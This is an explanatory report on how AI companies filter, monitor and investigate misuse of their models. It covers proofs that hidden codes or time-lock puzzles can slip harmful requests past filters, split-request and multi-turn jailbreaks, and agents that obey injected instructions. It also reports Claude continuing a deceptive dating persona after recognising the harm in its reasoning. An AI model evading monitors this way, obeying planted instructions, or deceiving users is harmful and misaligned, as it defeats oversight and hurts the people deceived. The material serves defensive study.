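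Another approach is to give an answer that would be acceptable whoever received it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. Training penalised unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewarded helpful ones, so the model learned to give partial or general answers where earlier models had refused. Compared with o3, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 was safer on dual-use requests and more helpful, and its remaining failures were less severe. The approach works when the danger lies in the details, as with a question about hazardous chemicals. It would do little to stop a romance scammer, who needs no dangerous details and could use a vaguer compliment almost as effectively.

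### Two mathematical limits

Two groups of researchers have proved that filters have limits even when the harm is in the content. Their proofs concern hidden content and limited computing time, not missing context.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s. The theorem states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a certain way, such as deleting the user's files, if some programs behave that way and others don't. No filter can therefore correctly judge all the code a model might write. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real ones. It also leaves open how many programs a filter can judge correctly. Antivirus software faces the same theoretical limit and still catches a great deal of malware.

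The paper's other main proof does apply to texts of limited length. It makes three assumptions:

- The model can rewrite its reply in any reversible code that the user describes.
- The user may know how to decode the reply, while the filter does not know which code they used.
- If a text is forbidden, an encoded version is also forbidden when the recipient can decode it.

Suppose a filter permits some texts and forbids others. For any permitted text, some code would turn a forbidden text into it. If the filter must be certain to keep forbidden content from the user, it has to forbid the permitted text too, because it cannot rule out that the user knows the code. Such a filter must therefore either forbid everything or permit everything.

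Real filters do not need certainty and can estimate that what looks like a soup recipe probably is one. The proof also covers only filters that judge the output alone. Glukhov and colleagues note that this strict result does not extend to methods that combine requests and outputs, and that they did not consider methods that read the model's internal activity. The proof therefore does not cover exchange classifiers or probes. Current models also fall short of the first assumption, since Claude Opus 4's science scores were lower under attacks that disguised its answers.

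Split requests can also get past such filters, so the researchers conclude that companies should treat misuse as a security problem. They recommend measures such as access controls and user monitoring, supplemented by filters.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider how much computing a filter can do. Their main proof is about filters that check requests, and it depends on time-lock puzzles. These are puzzles that someone can set quickly but that take a long time to solve, even with many computers working at once. The version in the paper asks the solver to compute

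*f*(*n*, *r*) = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. The solver has to square *r*, take the remainder, square the result, and so on, *t* times in a row. Whoever set the puzzle knows the two primes and can take a shortcut.

For example, if the primes are 3 and 11, *n* is 33. With *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, ten rounds of squaring give 16. The setter can instead divide the exponent, 2^10 = 1,024, by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and use the remainder, 4, as the new exponent, which gives 2^4 = 16. In practice the primes are so large that nobody is known to be able to work them out from *n* in a reasonable time.

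Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to lock a harmful request inside a prompt that looks innocent. They construct a model that finds the puzzle, solves it and carries out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model does not have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot tell the prompt from an ordinary one. The assumption about speed is realistic, because companies want filters to be much faster than the models they guard. The model is less realistic, because it was built to look for hidden puzzles, and the researchers acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. But they argue that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before, as in 2016, when a thief took more than $60 million through a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain.

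Their proof about outputs covers filters that check both the request and the reply, including filters that run for longer than the model. The researchers assume that an outside judge, which neither the model nor the filter can consult, determines what is harmful. The judge represents what would happen if someone acted on the output. For any model, they construct a second one whose outputs contain puzzles but look the same as the first model's to every efficient filter. They define the judge so that it solves the puzzles and declares the outputs harmful. The result therefore matters only where harm is very hard to recognise, such as in a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of customer. The researchers note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

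Both papers prove that no filter can work for every possible program, code or model. They do not estimate how many real attempts a filter stops or how many honest users it blocks, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to use one. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers stopped most of the automated attacks in the company's test, and that result is consistent with both proofs. The proofs also do not explain why filters miss the dating message, which contains no code or puzzle. Even with unlimited computing time, a filter could not determine from the message what the sender plans to do.

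### When content is enough

Purpose hardly matters for some content, most clearly sexual images of children. Potapov advises AI companies to test their safeguards without intentionally generating such images, so even safety teams have no exemption. Checking users' ages does not solve the problem, because adults can create the images. Some of the images are deepfakes of real children. Once an image has left the service, closing the account that made it does not remove the copies or stop people from making more.

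Detailed instructions for a chemical or biological weapon are similar. Very few people have a legitimate need for them, and anyone who has read them keeps the information after losing their account. Blocking such content before delivery can prevent harm that later detection cannot undo. A filter can also act on a new account's first request, when the company has no earlier activity to examine.

A simple calculation shows how much the severity of the harm matters. Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful, *H* the harm that blocking it would prevent, and *C* the cost of turning away a legitimate user. Blocking does more good than harm when

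*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If *H* is 20 times *C*, blocking is worthwhile only when more than about 1 request in 21 is harmful. If *H* is 10,000 times *C*, the threshold falls to about 1 in 10,000. Nobody can measure *H* and *C* precisely for a biological weapon, but the harm could be so large that a company can justify blocking many honest users. With the dating message, *H* is small even though the scam may ruin the victim, because a scammer whose request is blocked can write the message himself.

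Anthropic followed this reasoning with biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because its tests showed that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find elsewhere. The alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while the classifier improved. Anthropic loosened the filter in August by rewriting the constitution with advice from experts and describing harmless uses in more detail. Patients could then ask about their lab results with far fewer interruptions.

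Even in fields close to weapons development, some work that looks dangerous is legitimate. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers exploit this ambiguity by disguising dangerous tasks as ordinary research. A filter that ignores users' stated purposes is harder to fool with a cover story, but it also ignores true explanations. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks. Unless their organisation has access to Mythos, a vaccine researcher who asks how to grow a pathogen gets an answer from the less capable Opus 5, as would someone planning an attack.

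## How monitoring follows a user across requests

Usage monitoring keeps a record for each account, so the AI company can judge a new request together with earlier ones. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may ask the same question about a pathogen, but their other activity probably differs. The researcher's account might hold months of questions about storage temperatures and trial paperwork, while the attacker's might hold a dozen refused requests.

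### From a score to a ban

A monitoring system usually starts with the same kind of classifier that a filter uses. It scores each request, and often the reply too, and saves the scores under an identifier for the account, sometimes along with the text. It then combines the account's scores into one estimate of risk. Depending on that estimate, the company may do nothing, send a warning, restrict some features, have a person review the account, or ban it.

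The label may stand for one person or for a business with thousands of users. OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to some models when suspicious cybersecurity activity exceeds set thresholds. If a business has not sent a safety identifier for each end user, the suspension may cover all of its users. When OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it blocks that user's identifier completely. It currently has no way to unblock an identifier, so a mistaken block harms an honest user far more than one refused reply would.

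A company that monitors use can match its response to the level of risk. *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security* (Yu and Guo, 2026) borrows this idea from systems that detect payment fraud. The software updates a risk score before an AI agent takes a sensitive action, and compares the score with two thresholds. It allows the action if the score is below the lower threshold, and blocks and logs the action if the score is above the higher one. If the score is between the two, the software can disable sensitive tools, ask for confirmation or send the session for a closer check.

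### Adding up weak evidence

One way to combine scores is to add up how far each one exceeds the normal level. *SafeDream* (2026), a method for detecting jailbreaks that develop over several turns of a conversation, does this with the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a statistical technique from 1954. It first converts each risk score *r*, which lies between 0 and 1, into log-odds:

Λ = ln(*r* / (1 − *r*))

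After each turn, it updates a running total *G*:

new *G* = max(0, old *G* + Λ − *κ*)

Here *κ* is the average log-odds in harmless conversations, so the total stays near zero in ordinary use. The system raises an alarm when *G* reaches a chosen level.

Suppose *κ* is −3, the alarm level is 8, and a user sends a series of requests that each score 0.2. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would let them all through. But a score of 0.2 gives log-odds of about −1.39, so each request adds 1.61 to the total, and the fifth raises it to 8.07 and sets off the alarm. A request that scores 0.02 would lower the total by 0.89. The total cannot fall below zero, so months of harmless use cannot offset later misuse.

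*SafeDream* also defines a grey zone just below the alarm level, where the system runs a further analysis because the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive. If the zone began at 4 in this example, the third request would reach it.

CUSUM provably detects a change with the shortest possible delay for a given rate of false alarms. The proof assumes that the scores follow known statistical patterns before and after the change, but real users are less predictable. Adding up scores also cannot reveal misuse when every score is normal. For example, if a romance scammer's messages look as harmless as anyone else's, his total stays near zero however many he sends.

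Monitoring therefore also needs signals about behaviour. Yu and Guo's software counts repeated attempts and bursts of risky actions. It also flags when an agent emails a new recipient, or reads a sensitive file and later sends something outside the organisation. In their tests, the signals that connected several turns did almost as well alone as the full detector, which ran more than nine times as fast as detectors based on language models. But Yu and Guo generated the test sessions from templates and designed several of the signals around the same attack patterns. The results show that such signals take little computation, but provide little evidence of how well they would work on real users.

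### How Microsoft and Google monitor their customers

Microsoft publishes an outline of the system it uses for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. Classifiers assign severity levels to harmful text and images in requests and replies. Other software then scores the customer's pattern of use, based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts therefore raise the score.

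When these signs appear, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's requests and replies for review. By default a language model reviews them, and an employee may step in when the automated result is too uncertain. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend customers who fail to do so, or whose abuse is severe or recurring. In October 2025, Microsoft extended its published terms from OpenAI's models to a wider range that it calls Azure Direct Models.

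Microsoft permits some customers who handle confidential data to opt out of human review, but warns that its detection may then be less accurate. If automated checks still find signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to accept human review again.

This system assesses each customer's Azure resource as a whole (Qiyang, 2024, *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service*). Microsoft offers customers a separate tool for finding which of their own users are responsible for misuse. The customer attaches an anonymous ID to each request, and the tool gives each user an abuse score between 0 and 1, a weighted combination of the results from several classifiers and language models. It lists either the users above a threshold or a fixed number of the highest scorers. A list of the top 20 contains 20 users even when nobody has misused the service.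 Microsoft advises customers to confirm the result with other evidence before they slow down or suspend anyone.

The tool misses what its filters miss, because it reports only on users whose behaviour has led to blocked content. In Microsoft's 2025 documentation, the dashboard covered hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence. A romance scammer whose polite messages never triggered a filter would not be reported, even after sending a thousand.

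Google monitors some models more closely than others, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*:

- For most of its own models, Google runs classifiers on the traffic and may log a customer's prompts only after a classifier detects suspicious activity that needs investigation.
- For models it designates as Google Frontier Models, currently a version of Gemini 4 Argon called "Cyber Permissive", Google may log prompts and responses without waiting for a suspicion. It analyses patterns of use, partly by breaking text into "anonymized shingles", a term that usually means short, overlapping pieces.
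- For the most capable models from other companies, including Claude Fable and GPT Astra, Google logs all prompts and responses by default. Google and the model's developer both run automated tools on the logs.

In most cases, Google's employees may then read the flagged prompts and ask the customer for an explanation. Customers can lose access if they fail to address the problem or if their abuse is severe or recurring. Some customers' contracts exempt them from parts of this process.

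The September 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* described only logging that began after a suspicion. This collects less data about honest customers, but it is poorly suited to detecting a harmful task split across several requests. If every part looks harmless, no classifier flags it and Google has no reason to start logging. If a later part does raise suspicion, the earlier ones may be missing from the record. Full logging keeps the whole sequence, but a person or an automated system still has to recognise it as harmful.

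### Recent requests or the most suspicious ones

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a monitoring system must choose which past requests to evaluate alongside a new one. It can use the most recent requests or keep a store of the account's most suspicious requests, however old they are.

If an account has sent 300 requests, with six suspicious ones spread evenly among them, a window of the last 50 requests would contain about one of the six. A store of the 30 highest-scoring requests would contain all six, as long as no more than 24 harmless requests scored higher.

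Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of store on split requests in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. As motivation, they cite the case of a man who detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. According to press reports, he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. None of those questions was about how to build a bomb. He may not have been trying to hide anything, since people planning something complicated naturally ask about one part at a time.

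To test the detector, the researchers had an AI model write 4,800 dangerous questions. They kept only those that safety-trained models refused and weaker models could not answer, which left 50 questions about biology and some about cybersecurity. They then split these questions into smaller requests, and did the same with questions that models almost never refuse, taken from a public test. The detector had to tell the two sets of smaller requests apart.

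The researchers started with Llama Guard 3, the Meta classifier that also missed almost all the romance scams in Gressel and colleagues' test. Its AUC was 0.60 on individual split requests and 0.71 on jailbreaks; guessing gives 0.5. They then trained it on a fifth of the test material, which raised the AUC to 0.89 for jailbreaks but only 0.76 for split requests. This training made the test easier than real use, because a company would rarely have examples made in the same way as the misuse it was trying to detect.

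The researchers next asked the detector to judge users. They simulated people with between 10 and 400 past requests and kept each person's 30 most suspicious ones, using scores from the trained version of Llama Guard. A model then read the stored requests together, from the most to the least suspicious, and decided whether the user was harmful:

| Model | AUC for single requests | AUC for users, with the store |
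|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters, trained on split requests | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model was worse at judging single requests but much better at judging users. The researchers attribute this to its greater ability to learn from the text it is given. Recognising that several ordinary questions serve one purpose is a different task from rating each question, and a small classifier that is good at rating may gain little from the extra history. The two columns are not exactly comparable, because one measures how well the model ranks requests and the other how well it ranks people. The method needs only a small store for each user and one more run of a model.

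A window of recent requests worked well when about half of a harmful user's requests were harmful, but failed when that share was much lower. The store worked better in that case, but the false positive rate still rose substantially for every classifier tested when most of a harmful user's requests were harmless.

Heavy users accumulate more accidental evidence of misuse. If 2% of harmless requests happen to look suspicious, someone who has sent 10 requests will probably have no suspicious ones on record, but someone who has sent 400 will have about eight. A system sensitive enough to catch a harmful user with eight suspicious requests among 400 may also flag the harmless user. A company can compare users with others who are equally active, but then a harmful user with a lot of ordinary activity becomes harder to notice.

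Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues assume that the provider can trace all of a user's requests to that user, even across separate sessions. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that such monitoring weakens when a service cannot link activity to one identity.

### Escalating only when the evidence builds up

A service would be slow and expensive if a large model had to read a store of past requests before every reply. Some of the same researchers built a system in which the large model does this only occasionally (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*). They designed it for cyberattacks that use several accounts, so it groups requests by similar content instead of by account, but it accumulates evidence in much the same way as a per-account store.

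An ordinary monitor scores every request. The system then adds the request to the most similar group and keeps the most suspicious examples in each group, without duplicates. A language model reads a group's examples together when the highest scores in the group add up to more than a set threshold, or when a new request is suspicious by itself but not enough to refuse outright. The system added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

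The researchers inserted simulated attacks into a stream of harmless conversations and compared the system with a monitor that judged each conversation separately. They counted an attack as detected if the monitor blocked at least one of its harmful requests:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Separate conversations | 75.0% | 2.72% |
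| 10 | Combined evidence | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Separate conversations | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Combined evidence | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Combining the evidence also led to detection about 30% earlier in an attack, before the most harmful stages. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and a large real service has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

The system could catch more harmful conversations, but it would also wrongly block more harmless ones. In the stream with 100 times as much harmless traffic, it reached 85.0% recall with a false positive rate of 4.30%, while the separate monitor had a false positive rate of 9.01% at the same recall. A stream of this kind with 272 harmful conversations has 27,200 harmless ones, so the system would wrongly block something in about 1,170 of them.

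Six people then spent two months trying to get past successive versions. The researchers learned from these attempts that ambiguous examples stayed in the groups too long and caused many false positives, so they removed duplicates and showed the language model only the most suspicious examples. A per-account store needs similar care because one misunderstood request can count against an honest user for as long as it is kept.

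### What the user asks and what the agent does

When a model works as an agent, its actions provide evidence beyond the user's words. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested how much this evidence helps. Their University of Oxford benchmark contains about 6,200 agent transcripts. It follows one conversation at a time, so it measures how well a monitor uses the history of a session, not of an account.

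The benchmark covers two threats: requests split into three to thirteen parts, and injected instructions. In an injection, someone other than the user hides a command in material that the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent obeys it. The user is usually a victim, so adding the resulting alarm to the user's record would blame the wrong person.

The researchers tested 17 monitor set-ups, which differed in how much of the transcript they received and what they had to judge. These are the results for three of them, all run on Google's open-weight model Gemma 4:

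| What the monitor received | What it judged | AUC, split requests | AUC, injected instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | The agent's action | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Whole conversation so far | The combined purpose of the tasks | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Whole conversation so far | The agent's current action | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The monitor that judged the content of the conversation did slightly better on split requests, but its results on injected instructions were close to chance. This is because the harmless transcripts also contained injected instructions, and differed from the harmful ones only in that the agent refused to follow them. A monitor that reacts to the instruction will flag both kinds of transcript, and this one's false positive rate never fell below 63%.

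Giving the monitor the conversation history also helped. With false alarms limited to 10% of harmless transcripts, the monitor that received only the current message caught 78% of the harmful split requests, while the one that judged the same kind of action with the whole conversation caught 94%.

The AUC of 0.90 without any history is far higher than the 0.60 that Llama Guard reached on single split requests in 2025, partly because the tasks differ. An agent that carries out a harmful plan eventually has to do something visible, such as sending a phishing email. The earlier test used questions about biology and cybersecurity, and the user could combine the answers elsewhere. Monitoring an agent's actions is therefore most useful when the harm happens inside the service.

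### Detecting misuse at the right moment

A monitor scores the same on AUC and recall whether it flags a harmful conversation before or after the damage. Pramod and colleagues also measured the timing of flags, using a "harm window" that opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the step that completes the user's goal.

In one transcript, an agent drafts an email at message 14 that is designed to steal passwords, and at message 25 it commits to sending the email. It collects the passwords, logs in, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first alarm falls in the window from message 25 to message 68. An alarm at message 1 would be too early because nothing harmful has happened yet, and one at message 71 would be too late to stop the data from leaving.

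By this measure, every monitor did poorly on split requests. With false alarms again limited to 10%, most caught 78% to 96% of the harmful transcripts, but their first alarm fell inside the window in only 14% to 50%. The rate was 33% to 50% for monitors that judged the agent's actions and 17% for the monitor that judged the conversation's overall purpose, even though that monitor had the highest AUC in the table. On injected instructions, the monitor that judged actions with the full history raised its first alarm inside the window 95% of the time.

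Almost all the mistimed alarms on split requests came too early. Many came during preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and in one of the 21 the researchers inspected, the conversation contained nothing harmful up to that point. The content-based monitor often responded to the user's message just before the agent acted on it, one message before the window in which an alarm counted as well timed. Opening that window four messages sooner raised the share of well-timed alarms by 14 to 27 percentage points for the monitors they examined.

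An early alarm can be well founded. The limit on false alarms in harmless conversations still applied, so the monitors were responding to something more common in harmful ones. But at that stage the company would have little evidence to show a user who complained, and stopping the agent might interrupt legitimate work. An early alarm is easier to justify if it only adds to the account's record or prompts closer monitoring.

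There are reasons for caution about the exact percentages. One Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools they used. Another language model marked where the harm began in the split requests. When a different model repeated this for 40 transcripts, the two marked exactly the same message in 67.5% of them. The researchers also used the same transcripts to choose the best alarm threshold for timing and to calculate the scores. Choosing the threshold on separate transcripts lowered Gemma's results on split requests by about 12 percentage points on average. The benchmark does not test people who actively try to avoid the monitor.

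The researchers also made versions of the harmful conversations in which the agent refused as soon as the harm was about to begin. On most models, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these, well above the 10% limit. The content-based monitor usually gave the refusal itself a suspicion score of 8 to 9.3 out of 10.

Pramod and colleagues count flagged requests that the agent refused as false positives, because the agent did nothing harmful. That makes sense for a monitor that can halt an agent, since there is nothing left to halt. But a refused request is still evidence about the user's behaviour, and Microsoft treats repeated jailbreak attempts as a sign of intent whether or not they succeed. A system that both halts agents and tracks users needs to record whether the agent complied, so that it can let the session continue after a refusal and still count the attempt.

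## Finding and investigating coordinated deception

An account's history is little help when a group divides its work among many accounts. A fraud ring could give each of forty accounts one victim, so that each history looked like one slow courtship. To find the ring, the company would have to notice that the forty histories are connected.

### What connects the accounts

Some connections are technical: accounts may sign in through the same proxy (a server that relays traffic and hides its origin) or supply text to the same website. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an account whose logins investigators traced to proxies also used by a banned group of accounts. But the account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Honest users also share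 office networks and VPNs, so a shared proxy does not prove that people are working together.

Similar tasks can also connect accounts. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Their program requested the same batch whichever account it used: 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. Similarity is only a lead, though, because people can use the same method for other purposes. A Kenyan user who ordered political tweets in batches of exactly 50 also used this method to advertise shops.

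Other leads come from outside. OpenAI began investigating an account that wrote articles about African politics after a tip from Meta, and Anthropic found the Kenyan user after a tip from OpenAI. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner, alerted Anthropic to an operation that supplied propaganda to a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic found two of the nine influence operations in its report through outside tips, and it credits its own detection or investigations for the other seven.

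### Grouping conversations with Clio

Nobody can compare millions of conversations by hand. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to group them automatically. It works in four steps:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads each conversation and answers a set question, such as what the user wants done, leaving out private details. Ordinary software records simpler facts, such as the number of messages.
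2. **Cluster.** A second model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for answers with similar meanings. An algorithm called *k*-means then sorts the embeddings into groups, and the system drops any group with too few accounts or conversations.
3. **Summarise.** A language model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and short description, again without private details.
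4. **Audit.** A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

The *k*-means algorithm starts with a chosen number of centres. It assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Suppose four items are at positions 1, 2, 9 and 10 on a line, and the starting centres are at 1 and 2. At first, only the item at 1 belongs to the first centre, so the second centre moves to 7, the average of the other three. The item at 2 is now closer to the first centre, so it joins the item at 1, leaving 9 and 10 as the other group. The procedure is the same for embeddings, which have far more than one dimension.

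To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. The system assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test did not measure how much misuse Clio finds. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company can afford to repeat the analysis often.

The researchers also checked the privacy protections on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions. That result does not apply to searches for misuse, because for these searches Anthropic keeps the small groups, skips the final audit and can trace results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff may see these results.

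In one such search, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but when staff examined the accounts, they found a coordinated network producing spam and banned it. Clio also led them to accounts that used one elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and to others that resold access to Claude. Several of these operations varied their wording enough to escape a search for identical text, but Clio could still link their conversations because it groups them by meaning.

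Clio can also reveal errors in other controls. Tamkin and colleagues had a language model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating for each group with how often Anthropic's classifiers had flagged conversations in that group. The two measures broadly agreed (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect). But the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. The comparison treats the language model's ratings as correct, so it would not reveal mistakes that both methods made.

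Clio is a poor tool for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because such a case may never form a group. It also cannot establish what users intend, and Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically based on Clio's groups.

### Clio becomes Anthropic Insights

In August 2026, Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and reported on a trial that opened it to outside researchers. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three research groups each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations and received only the grouped results. When a study reveals misuse, Anthropic passes the grouped data to its safeguards team, so research on ordinary use can also produce leads for investigating misuse.

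Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the descriptions sometimes overstate harm, partly because the instructions for writing them slightly favour groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour. A question that asks for a problem in every conversation will also produce one, even if it is trivial. Researchers cannot check the descriptions against the conversations, but authorised safety staff can read conversations flagged for breaking the rules.

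Anthropic also asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the trial's results. In two weeks they identified nobody, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project. The audit did not cover Anthropic's internal use of the system, which includes searches for misuse. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered private details from up to 65% of the artificial medical conversations they targeted. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical on the live system, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the Imperial audit did not adequately rule it out. They prefer a system with mathematical privacy guarantees, such as Urania.

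### From a lead to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how human investigators take over once a group of accounts looks suspicious. They review the activity, try to identify who is behind it and ban the accounts. They then use what they learned to improve the company's classifiers and policies, and share relevant findings with governments and other companies.

Users who hide their identity often leave clues to it in their prompts and documents. Anthropic reports that people working for three Iranian propaganda bodies hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but named their institutions in conversation and had documents with official branding. OpenAI investigated accounts that drafted emails from a supposed Hong Kong consultancy. The users wrote their prompts in the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland, not the traditional ones usual in Hong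 Kong. Such clues vary in strength, so investigators state how confident they are in their conclusions. For example, Anthropic had only low confidence that a contractor for Chinese state security was behind an attempt to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria.

A ban may interrupt an operation without ending it. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a service that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, but the operator was back within days. So investigators also build detectors for an operation's habits, such as the Bangladeshi user's fixed batches, to recognise it under new accounts.

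### Matching posts to stored outputs

OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a set of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The users mostly wrote prompts in Russian and asked for posts in several languages. Some posts appeared under Rybar's name. Others appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to it, so readers could easily mistake them for independent opinions.

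OpenAI does not say what first drew its attention to the accounts. It found where the text was being covertly posted by searching the internet for ChatGPT's output. In one case, a user had asked for seven tweets in a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. Each tweet on its own was an ordinary short political comment. An output filter could not have recognised the deception, because it consisted of posting one user's tweets as the views of six people.

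This method does not need a watermark, but the company must have kept the outputs. Matching is easiest when people post the text unchanged, though in another operation OpenAI recognised an article after someone had removed its dashes. Even with a match, OpenAI could not confirm how the tweets had reached the six accounts, some of which may have belonged to people outside the operation.

The most popular tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views, while the least popular, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. OpenAI concludes that follower count probably mattered more than the use of AI, though six tweets are too few to settle this. A company that judged only the text would have had little reason to treat one tweet as more serious than another. OpenAI does not give the total number of posts that appeared before the ban. It rated the operation at the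 top of category 3 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads, from 1 (a single community on one platform) to 6.

Investigators can also use stored conversations to follow an operation that used other tools. In October 2025, a user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. Later that month, the same user asked it to edit a progress report on clearly the same campaign. OpenAI searched for a hashtag named in the report and found it on several sites, alongside memes that its models did not appear to have made. The refusal had kept ChatGPT out of the planning but had not stopped the campaign, and OpenAI learned this only from the later request. The campaign attracted little attention, and most of the posts on X and the art site Pixiv got no engagement.

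### A dating service run on Claude

The largest deception in Anthropic's report closely resembles the dating example used earlier. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, but about three quarters of the profiles were AI characters run on Claude. The rest belonged to real people whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow customers on social media, to convince suspicious customers that the service was genuine. Another company's model suggested replies for these workers to send.

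Customers paid for messages and matches with in-app coins. The characters were instructed never to reveal that they were automated, to avoid requests for photographs or calls, and to follow a fixed series of stages in each conversation. The studio's software also invented likes and visitors, and tracked which customers had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

Any single conversation looked like one from an ordinary companion app, in which an AI plays a character and the customer knows it. Anthropic says the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange", because the deciding fact was in the apps' advertising. In a few of the conversations that investigators sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its written reasoning, including when customers mentioned serious illness, but continued in character.

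Anthropic does not say which signal exposed the studio. Most of the studio's accounts belonged to Chinese proxy networks that resell access to AI models, and Anthropic says it often disrupts such accounts through its general checks for account abuse. It may therefore have detected these accounts from evidence unrelated to dating.

In two weeks of April 2026, before the ban, the operation used more than 4,700 characters to exchange messages with at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time, or about 500 per character. Anthropic does not report how much money customers lost. After banning the accounts, it gave relevant details to other AI companies whose models the studio had used, and to Apple and Google, whose app stores had carried the apps.

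### Seventy news sites and one customer

In another case, Anthropic does say what revealed the coordination. On 11 September 2025, apparently unconnected news websites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Investigators found about 70 such sites on shared hosting and traced them to one Claude account, and then to a French advertising agency.

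The agency used Claude to write articles and to rewrite real news with a political slant, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. A rewritten article looks much like one from any partisan newspaper. The evidence of deception was the invented journalists who signed the articles, the common hosting and the timing. More than 250 fake accounts on X also commented on the articles or shared them.

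Anthropic says it stopped the operation early, before it could build a real audience, and rated it category 2 on the Breakout Scale. But the agency had already published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and had registered the sites in mid-2025, months before the earliest ban the report covers.

### Detecting mass copying of a model

Companies also look for coordinated accounts when they suspect a competitor of copying their model through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers often distill their own models legitimately, but Anthropic prohibits covert, large-scale copying of Claude. It attributes such campaigns to several Chinese AI companies, which it says used networks of fraudulent accounts, some opened with stolen payment details. The largest campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between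 May and July 2026.

The average activity per account differed greatly between campaigns:

| Campaign and period | Accounts | Exchanges or requests | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | about 850 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, 10 days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 6 |

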